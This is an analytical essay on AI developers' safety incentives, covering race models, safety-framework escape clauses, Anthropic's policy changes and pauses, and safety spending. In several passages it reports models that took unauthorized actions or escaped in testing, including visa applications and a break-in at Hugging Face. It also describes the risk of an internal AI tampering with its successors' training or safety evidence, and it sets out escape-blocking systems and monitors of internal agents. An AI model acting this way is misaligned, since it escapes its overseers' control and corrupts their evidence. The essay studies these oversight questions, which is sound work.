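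Laufer and colleagues also assume in their game that the adapter can make up for whatever the developer leaves out. Real deployers often lack the access and staff for this. If an adapter couldn't meet the legal minimum on its own, the developer would lose the sale by cutting back on safety. Laufer and colleagues note that adapting a model can damage its existing safeguards, but in their game the adapter can only add safety.

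Most of the analysis assumes one developer, one adapter and a regulator that perfectly enforces its safety minimum. A developer with thousands of customers would gain little by making its model less safe for all of them just because a few work in a regulated industry. In the paper's example with three adapters, safety falls for all three, but they all face the same minimum. The paper has no data on whether any real law has backfired.

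The EU's duties on model developers apply now, and most of its duties on companies selling high-risk systems come later. This is the safer order, though the EU arrived at it by accident. It only loosely matches the safer case, because the duties on developers mostly concern testing, documents and risk management, and don't set a minimum level of safety for every use. A weak rule that applied only to makers of finished products would be closer to the dangerous case.

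### The drug-dose question under these laws

Suppose again that a model, this time in a consumer chat app, tells a person with epilepsy to reduce a drug too quickly. None of these laws would have required anyone outside the company to test that answer first. The EU doesn't treat the app as high-risk if its developer doesn't intend it for medical use. If the user died and the model was one of the most powerful, its developer would probably have to report a serious incident to the EU's AI Office, which could then ask questions. California's law probably wouldn't apply, because one death is far below its threshold for a catastrophe and bad advice isn't a loss of control over the model. New York's law probably wouldn't apply either.

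A hospital product that recommends doses would normally need an outside assessment under the EU's existing medical device rules. The AI Act would add its own requirements in August 2028. SB 53 and the RAISE Act add nothing specific to medicine, so in the United States medical oversight of the product depends on the FDA.

The AI Act's high-risk rules would apply to the bank's staff tool from December 2027 if the bank used it to decide who gets a loan. The rules would require tests of how the tool judges applicants, but nobody would have to test what it says about epilepsy drugs.

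Most of the AI Act doesn't apply inside the developer's own laboratory, because the Act largely exempts research and testing before a product goes on the market. But the code of practice calls for its signatories to assess systemic risks during development. SB 53 also covers this setting. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes risks from a model's development, storage and use, and large developers must regularly give the state a summary of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. These summaries are confidential, so rivals, customers and outside researchers can't check them.

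Before release, a model that gives a wrong dose does little harm, but one that escapes or is stolen could do a great deal. Anthropic's visa applications and OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face both came from models under test. The Centre for Future Generations' *Why we should regulate AI before development* argues that checks at release come too late for such dangers, and gives the unintended release of Meta's LLaMA model as an example. The think tank wants governments to define which systems are too risky to build and to demand safety guarantees before development starts. Under SB 53, California's officials can read a developer's summary of the risks but can't stop the experiment.

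## Do voluntary safety commitments survive competition?

Developers can promise to hold back a dangerous model even when nobody could force them to. OpenAI, Anthropic and others have published such promises in safety frameworks, which some laws now require. But a developer that keeps its promise while its rivals ignore theirs may fall behind and lose customers, staff and influence over how others build AI.

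### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team is randomly assigned a capability *c* between 0 and a maximum, *µ*, and then chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster, whatever precautions the other teams took.

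A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the "enmity" between teams. At an enmity of 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and at 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All *n* teams then choose the same level of safety, and each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount, *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*. Winning is worth *s* × *e* more to it than letting a rival win. But the cut also adds *ε* to the risk of disaster in the 1/*n* of cases where the team would have won anyway. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss:

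*s* × *e* / *µ* = 1/*n*, so *s* = *µ* / (*e* × *n*).

If the result is above 1, they take every precaution. With *µ* and *e* both equal to 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5, so the risk of disaster is 50%. Five teams choose 0.2, which raises the risk to 80%.

The table applies the paper's formulas with *µ* at 1.

| What each team knows | 2 teams, enmity 1 | 5 teams, enmity 1 | 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 5 teams, enmity 0.5 |
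|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Every team's capability | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

In this model, more teams and more enmity both raise the risk of disaster. More surprisingly, teams are safest when they know nothing about anyone's capability. When they all know each other's capabilities, the size of the lead limits how careful the leader can be. Suppose the leader is 0.2 ahead of the next team and enmity is 1. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, the runner-up could overtake it with a level just under 0.3. The runner-up would then have almost a 30% chance of success, which it prefers to certain defeat. To prevent this, the leader cuts its own safety level to 0.2 and wins with an 80% risk of disaster. In general, the highest safety level at which the leader can stay ahead is its lead divided by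 the enmity level.

The risk falls as *µ* rises, because skill then matters more than skipping precautions. Adding teams can even lower the risk if each team knows only its own capability, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is unlikely to beat many others. When *µ* is 6 and enmity is 0.5, the risk is about 2.1% with two teams and 0.5% with five.

These percentages aren't forecasts, because nobody can measure *µ* or *e* for real companies. The model also has a single finish line and no customers along the way, so it fits a contest to build self-improving AI better than the chatbot business, where companies release models several times a year and can recover from coming second.

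### When caution pays

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) are more hopeful in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*. They argue that developers lose a great deal if everyone is irresponsible and gain a great deal if everyone is responsible, and that developers' interests conflict less than people often think.

Suppose two developers each decide whether to be careful or to rush. The table gives one developer's profit in billions of dollars.

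| | Rival is careful | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Developer is careful | 4 | 0 |
| Developer rushes, accidents cost it nothing | 5 | 2 |
| Developer rushes, accidents cost it 1.5 | 3.5 | 0.5 |

If accidents cost the developer nothing, it earns more by rushing, whatever its rival does. The same is true for the rival, so both rush and each earns $2 billion, when each could have earned $4 billion if both had been careful. This is a prisoner's dilemma. If rushing instead brings an expected $1.5 billion in losses from lawsuits and lost customers, the developer does best by matching its rival's choice. It will be careful if it thinks the rival is more than 50% likely to be careful too.

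Askell and colleagues list five conditions that favor cooperation, each matching part of this example. "Trust" is the developer's confidence that its rival will be careful. "Shared upside" is the 4 that each earns if both are careful, and "shared downside" is the low profit if both rush. "Low advantage" means that a developer gains little by rushing alone, and "low exposure" means that it loses little by being careful alone. Exposure can matter a lot. For example, if a government contract raised the lone careful developer's profit from nothing to $0.4 billion, a developer would need only about 17% confidence in its rival to justify being careful.

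The argument is weaker when other people bear the harm. If accidents cost the developer only $0.5 billion because courts and customers miss most of the damage, rushing is again more profitable whatever the rival does. Developers are therefore more likely to cooperate on reliability than on resistance to misuse, unless the law makes them pay for misuse.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) also argues that racing isn't always the best choice, partly because it makes rivals more likely to race. But that reason won't persuade a developer that already expects its rivals to rush.

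In the experiment reported in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), paired participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. Unsafe choices immediately brought faster progress and more money, but added to a risk that could reach 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version of the game. Participants' willingness to take risks could not explain unsafe development alone, because early choices, the opponent's behavior and fear of falling behind also contributed. Participants bore the risk themselves, as unsafe developers do in the mathematical model in *To regulate or not* (2019). A real company, however, can leave other people to bear part of the damage.

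### Escape clauses

Some safety frameworks let developers change their requirements in response to a careless rival. In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements." OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism.

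OpenAI decides for itself whether it has met these conditions. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, the company's leaders can approve or reject its safety staff's recommendations, and a board committee oversees the leaders' decisions.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) had an escape clause from the start, according to Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organization GovAI. The 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency," such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. Under the broader second version, Anthropic might lower its safeguards if a competitor had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protection.

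A clause that lets a developer relax its safety commitments when a rival is less careful makes sense if the developer's restraint would only cause it to lose the market to that rival. But if every developer adopts such a clause, the least careful company can release all the others from their commitments. The clause also weakens a commitment before anyone invokes it, because rivals know the commitment may not hold.

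### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic had described its Responsible Scaling Policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. On February 24, 2026, it replaced the policy and dropped its commitment to a unilateral pause.

Anthropic explains in the current version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that the overall danger depends on all developers. If it paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace," and it would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic said this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for, so it changed its commitment before any rival had forced it to.

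Williams and Freund give another reason. Anthropic's old policy required it to add expensive safeguards or pause once its models reached a certain level of capability. Anthropic itself decided whether a model had reached that level, so it had an incentive not to declare that one had.

Anthropic still promises to delay a model in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models, such as one that could replace its entire research staff at a competitive cost.

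| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk | Match or exceed their precautions, and delay until it can |
| A competitor has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

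Anthropic's promise to delay while it is ahead closely resembles the race model, in which the leader can be only as careful as its lead allows. Anthropic makes no firm promise for a close race against a careless rival, which the model predicts is the most dangerous case. It says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too.

Williams and Freund think the change makes Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks, because breaking a public promise to pause would have attracted more scrutiny than a report that admits high risk and justifies going ahead. They also fear that other companies will weaken their own frameworks. They suggest that Anthropic could have promised minimum spending or staffing for its safety goals, since neither depends on what rivals do.

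Williams and Freund are still fairly positive overall. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and added regular risk reports, which also cover some models it uses only internally. They doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused, and they prefer an honest account of its limits to a promise it wouldn't keep. That is reasonable, but even a promise that a company might break can make it work harder on safeguards beforehand, because breaking the promise would be embarrassing.

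On November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, released a much harsher judgment, *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It accuses the company of racing to build self-improving AI while warning about it, and of using "safety branding" to attract investors and staff. It concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company." *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the organizers cite the February decision. More than 1,000 people signed within a week, according to the Center's own newsletter, *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

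The signers include the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and Guillaume Verdon, a prominent advocate of faster AI development. Such different people are unlikely to share one ideology, though several founded or run other technology companies. They are right that Anthropic weakened its pledges, but their claim that it did so "quietly" seems unfair for the February change, since Anthropic published the new policy with its reasons.

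### The six-week delay

On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive announced several costly steps that the policy did not require. The company had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve the model's alignment (how well it follows human intentions and values) and protect its weights (the learned numbers a thief would need to copy it). In *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, Nolan (2026) reports that Anthropic was also moving more than 100 employees from building models to safety and security work, after moving dozens in earlier months.

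Separately, Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse classifiers, which detect and block dangerous requests, improved. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the company's admission that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard" it wanted for more capable models.

*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that no incident had prompted the training delay. He called six weeks very substantial in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is about half of a three-month lead.

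The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that wants a much longer pause, estimates that Anthropic's six-week training delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days. Lifland (2026) explains in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that Anthropic's other research continues during the delay. Its researchers can add any improvements they find to the delayed model, which may then be better than the one they would have trained in November. Lifland thinks the estimate is slightly too low, but even a week would be far less than six weeks.

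However, the delay wasn't mainly meant to postpone dangerous capabilities. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to make its weights much harder to steal, the delay could be worthwhile even if those capabilities arrive on almost the same date. How much it helps depends on the work done by January, and Amodei said the company might wait longer if progress was unsatisfactory.

The delay shows that a leading developer will sometimes accept a serious commercial cost without being ordered to. It is weaker evidence that a developer will protect strangers at its own expense, because Anthropic also protects itself by guarding its weights, since a thief could give its most valuable product to a competitor. The paused releases are better evidence of restraint because misuse filters mainly protect people who aren't customers, though lawsuits and government pressure also give Anthropic some reason to improve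 them.

### Who holds a company to its word?

Employees are probably the strongest check, because a developer can't quickly replace its best researchers. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says that when candidates choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. This is a plausible way to start what he calls a "Race to the Top," but he gives no figures and is describing his own company's success.

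Staff can enforce a promise only if they know when the company breaks it. Anthropic lets employees report violations anonymously and promises not to use contracts to stop them from raising safety concerns. Until July 2026, it also promised to share complete risk reports with all staff who had regular clearance. Since then, it has promised to share them with at least 200 employees, while others see a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic wanted to protect sensitive information as it grew, but the change means fewer people can check the complete reports.

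As a last resort, employees can resign. Nolan reports that several prominent safety researchers broke with Anthropic in recent months, and that one former employee spoke at a protest outside its offices. These departures damage the company's reputation but also remove people who might have argued for caution inside it.

A founder's convictions can help a company keep a costly promise, as Anthropic's refusal to drop its limits on military use suggests. But conviction can also encourage racing. Anthropic co-founder Dario Amodei writes that authoritarian states must not build AI first. In the race model, a team has high enmity if it thinks a rival's victory would be terrible, and it accepts more risk to prevent that victory even if it fears a disaster.

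In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects that Anthropic's strategy encourages others to race on capability as well as on safety. Amodei acknowledges that being ahead accelerates the field but believes that a leader can pull others toward better practices more strongly. Both effects are plausible, and nobody has measured which is larger.

Corporate structure offers some protection. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors may weigh a public purpose against profit. Delaware law lets shareholders, but not members of the public who might be harmed, sue if directors ignore that balance. The company also has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can request outside reviews of risk reports and must approve the reviewers. But the board can change the safety policy without the trust's consent after consulting it. Anthropic also pays for an outside review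 about once a year of whether it followed its main procedures, but not of whether its decisions were safe.

Nolan reports that Anthropic's shares rose roughly 7% when the market opened after the November 30 announcement, although public shareholders might be expected to punish delays. Investors may have thought that better security protected the company's long-term value, or taken the delay as a sign that the next model would be powerful. Rumors of an AI breakthrough in breaking encryption had also circulated over the weekend. One morning's trading can't show how shareholders would react to a year-long pause while a rival took Anthropic's customers.

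### Agreements between rivals

A joint agreement could remove much of the competitive disadvantage of caution, since no company would fall behind by waiting. In June 2026 Anthropic called for a coordinated slowdown among leading developers but not a unilateral pause, according to The Next Web. According to an analysis published by Fudan University, the proposal is conditional on leading laboratories in several countries stopping together, with effective verification, which implies that both the United States and China would have to take part.

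Even an agreement among American companies could violate antitrust law. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and companies that jointly delay new products can look like a cartel limiting supply. A safety motive may not be a defense. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding. The society argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings, but the court held that private companies could not replace competition with their own view of public safety.

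Safety agreements between competitors warrant suspicion. In 1969 the Justice Department accused American carmakers of using a cooperation agreement to slow the development of pollution controls. The carmakers settled without admitting wrongdoing. AI developers could similarly agree on a modest standard and stop competing to exceed it.

Developers can generally choose safer options, such as publishing safety research, helping to write technical standards and lobbying together for a law that binds them all. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that leading companies signed a joint "Pacing the Frontier" letter, although neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was stopping development. Each company can also publish its own conditional promise, as Anthropic has done, without negotiating with its rivals. That is probably less risky than an agreement,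 though a court could still ask whether the companies had coordinated.

Amodei suggests that Congress empower a federal agency to decide when a pause is warranted. Companies that obeyed a legal order would not be making a private agreement, and they would no longer have to guess what their rivals would do.

Any such arrangement needs a way to check compliance. Askell and colleagues want developers to have more reason to trust one another, while Armstrong and colleagues find that more information can increase danger. These positions conflict less than they seem to, because the dangerous information in Armstrong and colleagues' race model is about capability. Outside evaluators could tell rivals whether a developer had kept its safety promises without revealing how close it was to its next breakthrough. This could be difficult in practice, since the precautions a developer needs depend partly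 on what its AI system can do.

### Models without customers

Competition may weaken safety most when a developer uses a model only inside the company. No buyer can complain about the model, and the developer may want to use it immediately to write code and help build the next one, so each week of testing delays both models.

Anthropic warns that an AI system used widely within a developer could manipulate the training of its successors or tamper with the evidence used to judge their safety. The harm might then be built into a successor before the company offered it to any customer.

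The two leading companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, tightened their controls after models misbehaved in testing in 2026. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's new tools should alert safety and security staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, and pause the model automatically if staff can't resolve the alert within another 30 minutes. Anthropic built a system that blocks apparent attempts to escape a test environment and alerts a human. It also cut off most outbound internet traffic from its computing clusters by default. According to Axios, about 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy work, and teams that Anthropic reassigned had to meet security criteria before returning to their old jobs. Those criteria resemble a release condition, but Anthropic sets and checks them itself.

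Anthropic has also limited internal use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring. As an experiment, it will now wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to help develop future ones. Amodei proposes a legal minimum wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days for significantly more capable models.

Lifland gives the AI Futures Project's median estimates of how much these waiting periods would slow AI development if developers kept to them as AI took over AI research.

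| Waiting period before internal research use | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

These estimates are very uncertain, but they suggest that a 14-day wait for every new model would slow progress more than a single six-week training delay. The wait recurs with each generation and stops the developer from immediately using its best model to speed up research. A developer under pressure therefore has more to gain from abandoning the wait.

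Anthropic has given outside evaluators, including the testing organization METR, what it calls "employee-like access" to its models. These evaluators may notice a broken promise that customers would never see. But Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, wants the government, rather than evaluators, to have the power to block dangerous training and internal use. Until a law grants that power, evaluators can object to a serious problem, but the company decides whether to stop.

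## Does safety spending follow outside pressure?

A developer that cares only about profit keeps a safety property when its cost, *c*, is less than *d* × *L*, the expected loss from dropping it. If real developers behave this way, three predictions follow:

- Developers invest most in properties that a regulator, buyer or court can check.
- They invest less in protecting third parties, and less in the safety of models that only their own staff use.
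- They invest more in a property after somebody makes an enforceable demand for it.

These predictions would be weaker if developers spent heavily to protect strangers when no law or customer had demanded it, or if they neglected a fault that courts regularly punish.

### What developers disclose

A company that sells shares to the public must report its costs in securities filings, but accounting rules don't require a separate line for safety. The salaries of an engineer who improves a misuse filter and one who improves a model's coding can both count as research and development. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October, restates the company's public-benefit purpose, but that legal purpose doesn't specify how much the company spends on safety.

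*Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts Anthropic's cash at $131 billion and its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. One percent of those commitments would be about $8 billion, so a slight change in how the company divides its computing power would matter far more than any grant it could make to outside researchers.

Other figures come from news reports, company announcements and the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which covers nine developers and uses evidence up to June 3.

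| Measure | Figures | Why they are hard to compare |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | OpenAI pledged 20% in 2023; one team reportedly got 1–2% | The percentages may refer to different totals |
| Staff | Z.ai has 10 or more technical safety staff; Anthropic moved over 100 people to safety and security | One is a total and the other a change |
| Grants to outside researchers | OpenAI committed $7.5 million to one fund; Google DeepMind's fund gives $5–15 million a year | They leave out work inside the company |
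| Published safety papers since 2023 | Anthropic 46, Google DeepMind 40, OpenAI 28 | A small experiment counts as much as a large project |
| Independent grades | Anthropic C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind C | They rate visible practices, not money |

The institute asked each developer how many technical staff worked mainly on safety. Five of the nine answered its survey, but only Z.ai, a Chinese company, gave a number. Z.ai's team handles immediate product safety, such as stopping users from getting around safeguards. OpenAI listed eight areas of safety research without saying how many people worked in each. The Anthropic figure, which Nolan reported in November, combines safety with security, and some of those employees presumably protect the company's own property.

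The count of papers is more detailed. Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the tracking site AI Lab Watch, compiled the list up to July 2025, and the institute extended it. The list includes research that could plausibly help prevent large-scale harm from misuse or from models with the wrong goals. It excludes papers on models making up answers, so it mostly omits research on the kind of reliability that customers notice.

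| Developer | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | January–May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 7 | 11 | 20 | 8 |
| Google DeepMind | 13 | 11 | 9 | 7 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 12 | 9 | 5 |
| Meta | 0 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The top three companies published 90% of these papers. Outside pressure alone can't easily explain this, because xAI operates under much the same American laws as Anthropic and published nothing on the list. The top three also diverged in 2025, as lawsuits and new laws arrived. Anthropic's output nearly doubled, while the combined output of OpenAI and Google DeepMind fell from 23 papers to 18. Companies may keep their most useful safety work secret, so publishing fewer papers doesn't prove that they put less effort into safety.

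### OpenAI's 20% pledge

In July 2023 OpenAI said it would devote 20% of the computing power it had secured so far to Superalignment, a new team working on how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Fortune (2024) reported, citing half a dozen sources, that the team never received that share and that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. OpenAI disbanded the team in less than a year. Jan Leike, who had led it with Ilya Sutskever, wrote when he resigned that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute," according to Quartz. daily.dev's summary of a later New Yorker investigation, *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here's what OpenAI actually spent*, puts the team's share at 1–2%.

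OpenAI has since said that the pledge always covered safety work across the whole company over several years, and that the company was still keeping it. The wording makes this hard to check, because even a very low share of current computing use could be consistent with the pledge. Suppose a company has secured 100 units of computing power and pledges 20 of them to safety over four years, or five a year. If it uses 50 units in the first year, safety gets 10% of that year's total. If its use later grows to 500 units a year, the same five units are only 1%.

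The rejected requests are harder to explain away. The pledge included a number, but nobody outside OpenAI could measure progress toward it or penalize the company for missing it. The pledge was also meant to support research on a future danger that no customer was complaining about. Under these conditions, the inequality predicts that product work will take priority, and Leike thought it had.

OpenAI moved the team's remaining researchers into its wider research division. In *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, Holmes acknowledges that critics had good reason to doubt the new structure. The team's headcount fell to zero, even though some of its researchers may have continued the same work.

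### What the independent grades measure

Seven outside experts graded the developers in six areas for the Future of Life Institute's index, and the institute averaged their grades. Meta followed the top three with a D+, and Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud came next with a D-. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The order at the top had barely changed since the previous edition in December 2025, when Fortune (2025) reported that the same three companies led with a C+ or C.

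The leaders did best at sharing information, with grades from B- to B+. They did worst at "existential safety," which covers plans and research for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. Anthropic and OpenAI got a D+ in that area, Google DeepMind got a D, and the other six failed.

This pattern fits the prediction that developers invest in what outsiders can check, but it is partly a result of how the grading works. Reviewers can easily see whether a company publishes a document. A high grade for controlling superhuman AI may be out of reach at any budget, because nobody yet knows how to do it. The institute also says it can't assess what companies spend on protecting their models from theft, because they rarely disclose it. The grades are more useful for comparing developers than for comparing kinds of safety.

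### Children and privacy

Investment followed an enforceable demand most clearly in the protection of young and distressed users. After the families' lawsuits, OpenAI added parental controls. By June 2026, its standard pre-launch tests also included simulated conversations about self-harm and emotional dependence, in which the simulated user responds to what the model writes. Earlier tests had used fixed dialogues, which can miss problems that develop over a long exchange. OpenAI also set up an expert council on wellbeing and a $2 million grant program for research on AI and mental health.

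The grants fit the predictions less well. OpenAI committed almost four times as much, $7.5 million, to a fund for research on misaligned AI, although nobody was suing it over misalignment. Both sums are probably small compared with its internal spending, so they are better evidence of which outside research OpenAI wants than of its overall priorities.

None of the figures above isolates spending on privacy, but business customers already ask about it in questionnaires and contracts, as earlier sections described. They may also punish developers that handle privacy badly. Mowshowitz mentions problems with how Anthropic's Fable model retains customers' data as one reason the company's growth slowed in the third quarter of 2026.

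Privacy can conflict with protecting third parties. To catch a criminal who spreads an attack over many conversations, a developer needs to keep records of those conversations, but an honest business customer may want it to keep none. A profit-seeking developer would side with the customer unless somebody could penalize it for the crime.

### Fable and Mythos

Safeguards against cyberattacks and biological weapons mostly protect strangers, so the predictions imply that developers will neglect them. Anthropic, however, sells the same underlying model in two versions that differ in these safeguards, according to its announcement *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, and anyone can buy it. Organizations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos.

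The split began with an earlier Mythos model, which found thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers. It could write working attacks for some of them for under $50 a run. Anthropic restricted access to the model and, in June 2026, publicly released Fable 5, a successor with safeguards. Within days, the US Commerce Department issued an export-control directive ordering the company to suspend Fable 5, citing national security. The department later applied similar restrictions to an OpenAI model.

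Anthropic restricted Mythos before the Commerce Department intervened over Fable, so the intervention can't explain the decision to restrict Mythos. It could help explain why the safeguards on Fable 5.2 are so strong. After a government pulls a product from sale, the developer has a strong reason to avoid giving it cause to pull the next version. The episode also showed that existing export-control powers could stop a release in the United States, which neither California's law nor New York's can do.

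Selling two versions also makes the safeguards cheaper. Suppose strict filters would cost Anthropic $600 million a year in sales to security firms, because their ordinary work looks like an attack. If Anthropic can keep $500 million of those sales by offering vetted firms an unfiltered version, the filters cost it $100 million a year. A developer in that position might keep the filters even if it expected to lose only $150 million a year without them.

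Who the victims are also matters. The sexual images described earlier mostly harm private individuals, who struggle to trace the cause. A tool that breaks into every major operating system threatens banks, software companies and governments, which can investigate an attack and retaliate against the developer. The prediction that developers neglect third parties should probably be limited to those who have no way to punish the developer.

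### Models inside the company

Evidence about internal models mostly fits the predictions. OpenAI's survey answers indicate that outside testers finished testing only after the model was in broad use within the company. The index's reviewers urged OpenAI to evaluate the risks of internal use earlier. Z.ai said its requirements were less strict for internal use than for release. The institute found no public plan from Z.ai, xAI, DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud or Mistral for monitoring internal use.

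OpenAI spends computing power on monitoring its own agents. One of its most capable models, running at maximum effort, reviews the full record of what internal coding agents do, including their written reasoning. It alerts staff when an agent seems to act against the user's wishes or the company's security rules. Anthropic has promised to centralize its logs of important development work and have AI search them for threats.

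Neither company needed a customer to ask for this, but both have selfish reasons to do it. An uncontrolled agent could harm the developer first, by deleting its code or leaking its most valuable model. A harder test would be a case where an internal model endangered only outsiders and monitoring it slowed the company's research. Anthropic already treats some stricter controls, such as enforcing usage rules against employees up to the chief executive, as recommendations for the whole industry rather than as its own commitments.

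### What the laws asked for and what they left out

Changes to the companies' published safety frameworks are a clearer test of the law's effect, because European and American laws require some parts of these documents and not others.

The index's reviewers found that five American developers published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached. Meta added loss of control to its list of risks and promised to send authorities summaries of the dangers from internal use, as California requires of large developers. Anthropic now has both a voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy and a Frontier Compliance Framework, which covers a wider set of risks. The voluntary policy leaves out cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, two of the four risks in Europe's code of practice.

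Over the same period, these companies weakened their promises to stop. In the first version of its framework, Google DeepMind said that in some circumstances "we would put on hold further deployment or development." The second version said only that the response "may involve" a pause, and the third dropped the commitment. Meta replaced "Stop" with "Develop with Mitigations" as its response to the highest level of danger. None of the laws sets a level of danger at which a developer must stop. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) observes that the voluntary system began to erode before governments had a durable alternative.

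This is the strongest support for the prediction about enforceable demands, since the same companies strengthened what the law required and weakened what it didn't. But the evidence concerns documents, and a company can add a risk to a list without hiring anybody to reduce it. Competition alone could also explain the weaker promises.

The failing grade of Mistral, a French company, is weak evidence about whether European regulation works. The AI Act applies to all developers that sell in Europe, wherever they are based, and the Commission couldn't fine them until August 2026, two months after the institute stopped collecting evidence.

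### Safeguards that nobody demanded

Anthropic's actions fit the predictions least well. It restricted Mythos, refused to drop its limits on military use when a very large customer insisted, and delayed training its next model in November. No law required any of this. A month before the delay, Mowshowitz had concluded from the filing that Anthropic would not slow down on its own and was playing down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. The delay suggests that the company was more willing to make them than it told investors, at least when that meant a six-week delay.

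A developer can give up a great deal of money for these safeguards and still leave many of the people at risk unprotected. The index's reviewers still criticized Anthropic's "questionable military engagements." When reporters asked Amodei about a strike that reportedly killed around 120 children, he conceded that he didn't know how the military had used the company's AI, but said the use didn't violate Anthropic's limits because a human had made the final decision.

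### Other reasons to invest

Conviction is the simplest explanation for such cases. Anthropic's founders can act on their convictions because ordinary investors would struggle to make the company change course. A company the founders own will hold 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters, and a trust with no financial stake can elect most of the board. Conviction could also explain why Anthropic and xAI behave so differently under the same laws.

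Safety work also helps with recruitment. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) predicts that companies with a good reputation for safety will attract better staff and more customers. Anthropic runs a four-month program that pays outside researchers to work on safety with its staff as mentors. The program produces research and lets the company try out possible employees.

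Companies may be preparing for laws that don't exist yet. Building a testing team takes time, so a developer that expects strict rules in two years has reason to start now. This is still a response to outside pressure, but it is easy to mistake for conviction because it starts before there are any rules to enforce.

Finally, some safety work makes the product better. Delaney and colleagues sorted 80 safety papers that Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind published between January 2022 and July 2024. The largest group, 39%, was about human feedback. In the basic method, people rate a model's answers, and the developer trains the model to give more answers like the ones people preferred. Researchers developed this as a safety technique, but it also made chatbots much more helpful, and polite, useful chatbots are easier to sell. None of the 80 papers was about controlling a model that might be working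 against its developer.

Product benefits don't explain everything in that list. The second-largest group, at 24%, tried to work out what happens inside models, which brought in little immediate revenue. Delaney and colleagues also identified three neglected topics that they thought companies would gain little extra incentive to study in future. One, covered by just one paper, was building small, deliberately deceptive models to test safety methods on. By 2026 Anthropic was funding outside researchers to work on this, and both Anthropic and OpenAI were supplying mentors. The companies may have acted out of conviction, to recruit, or because agents had become common enough for deception to be a commercial problem.

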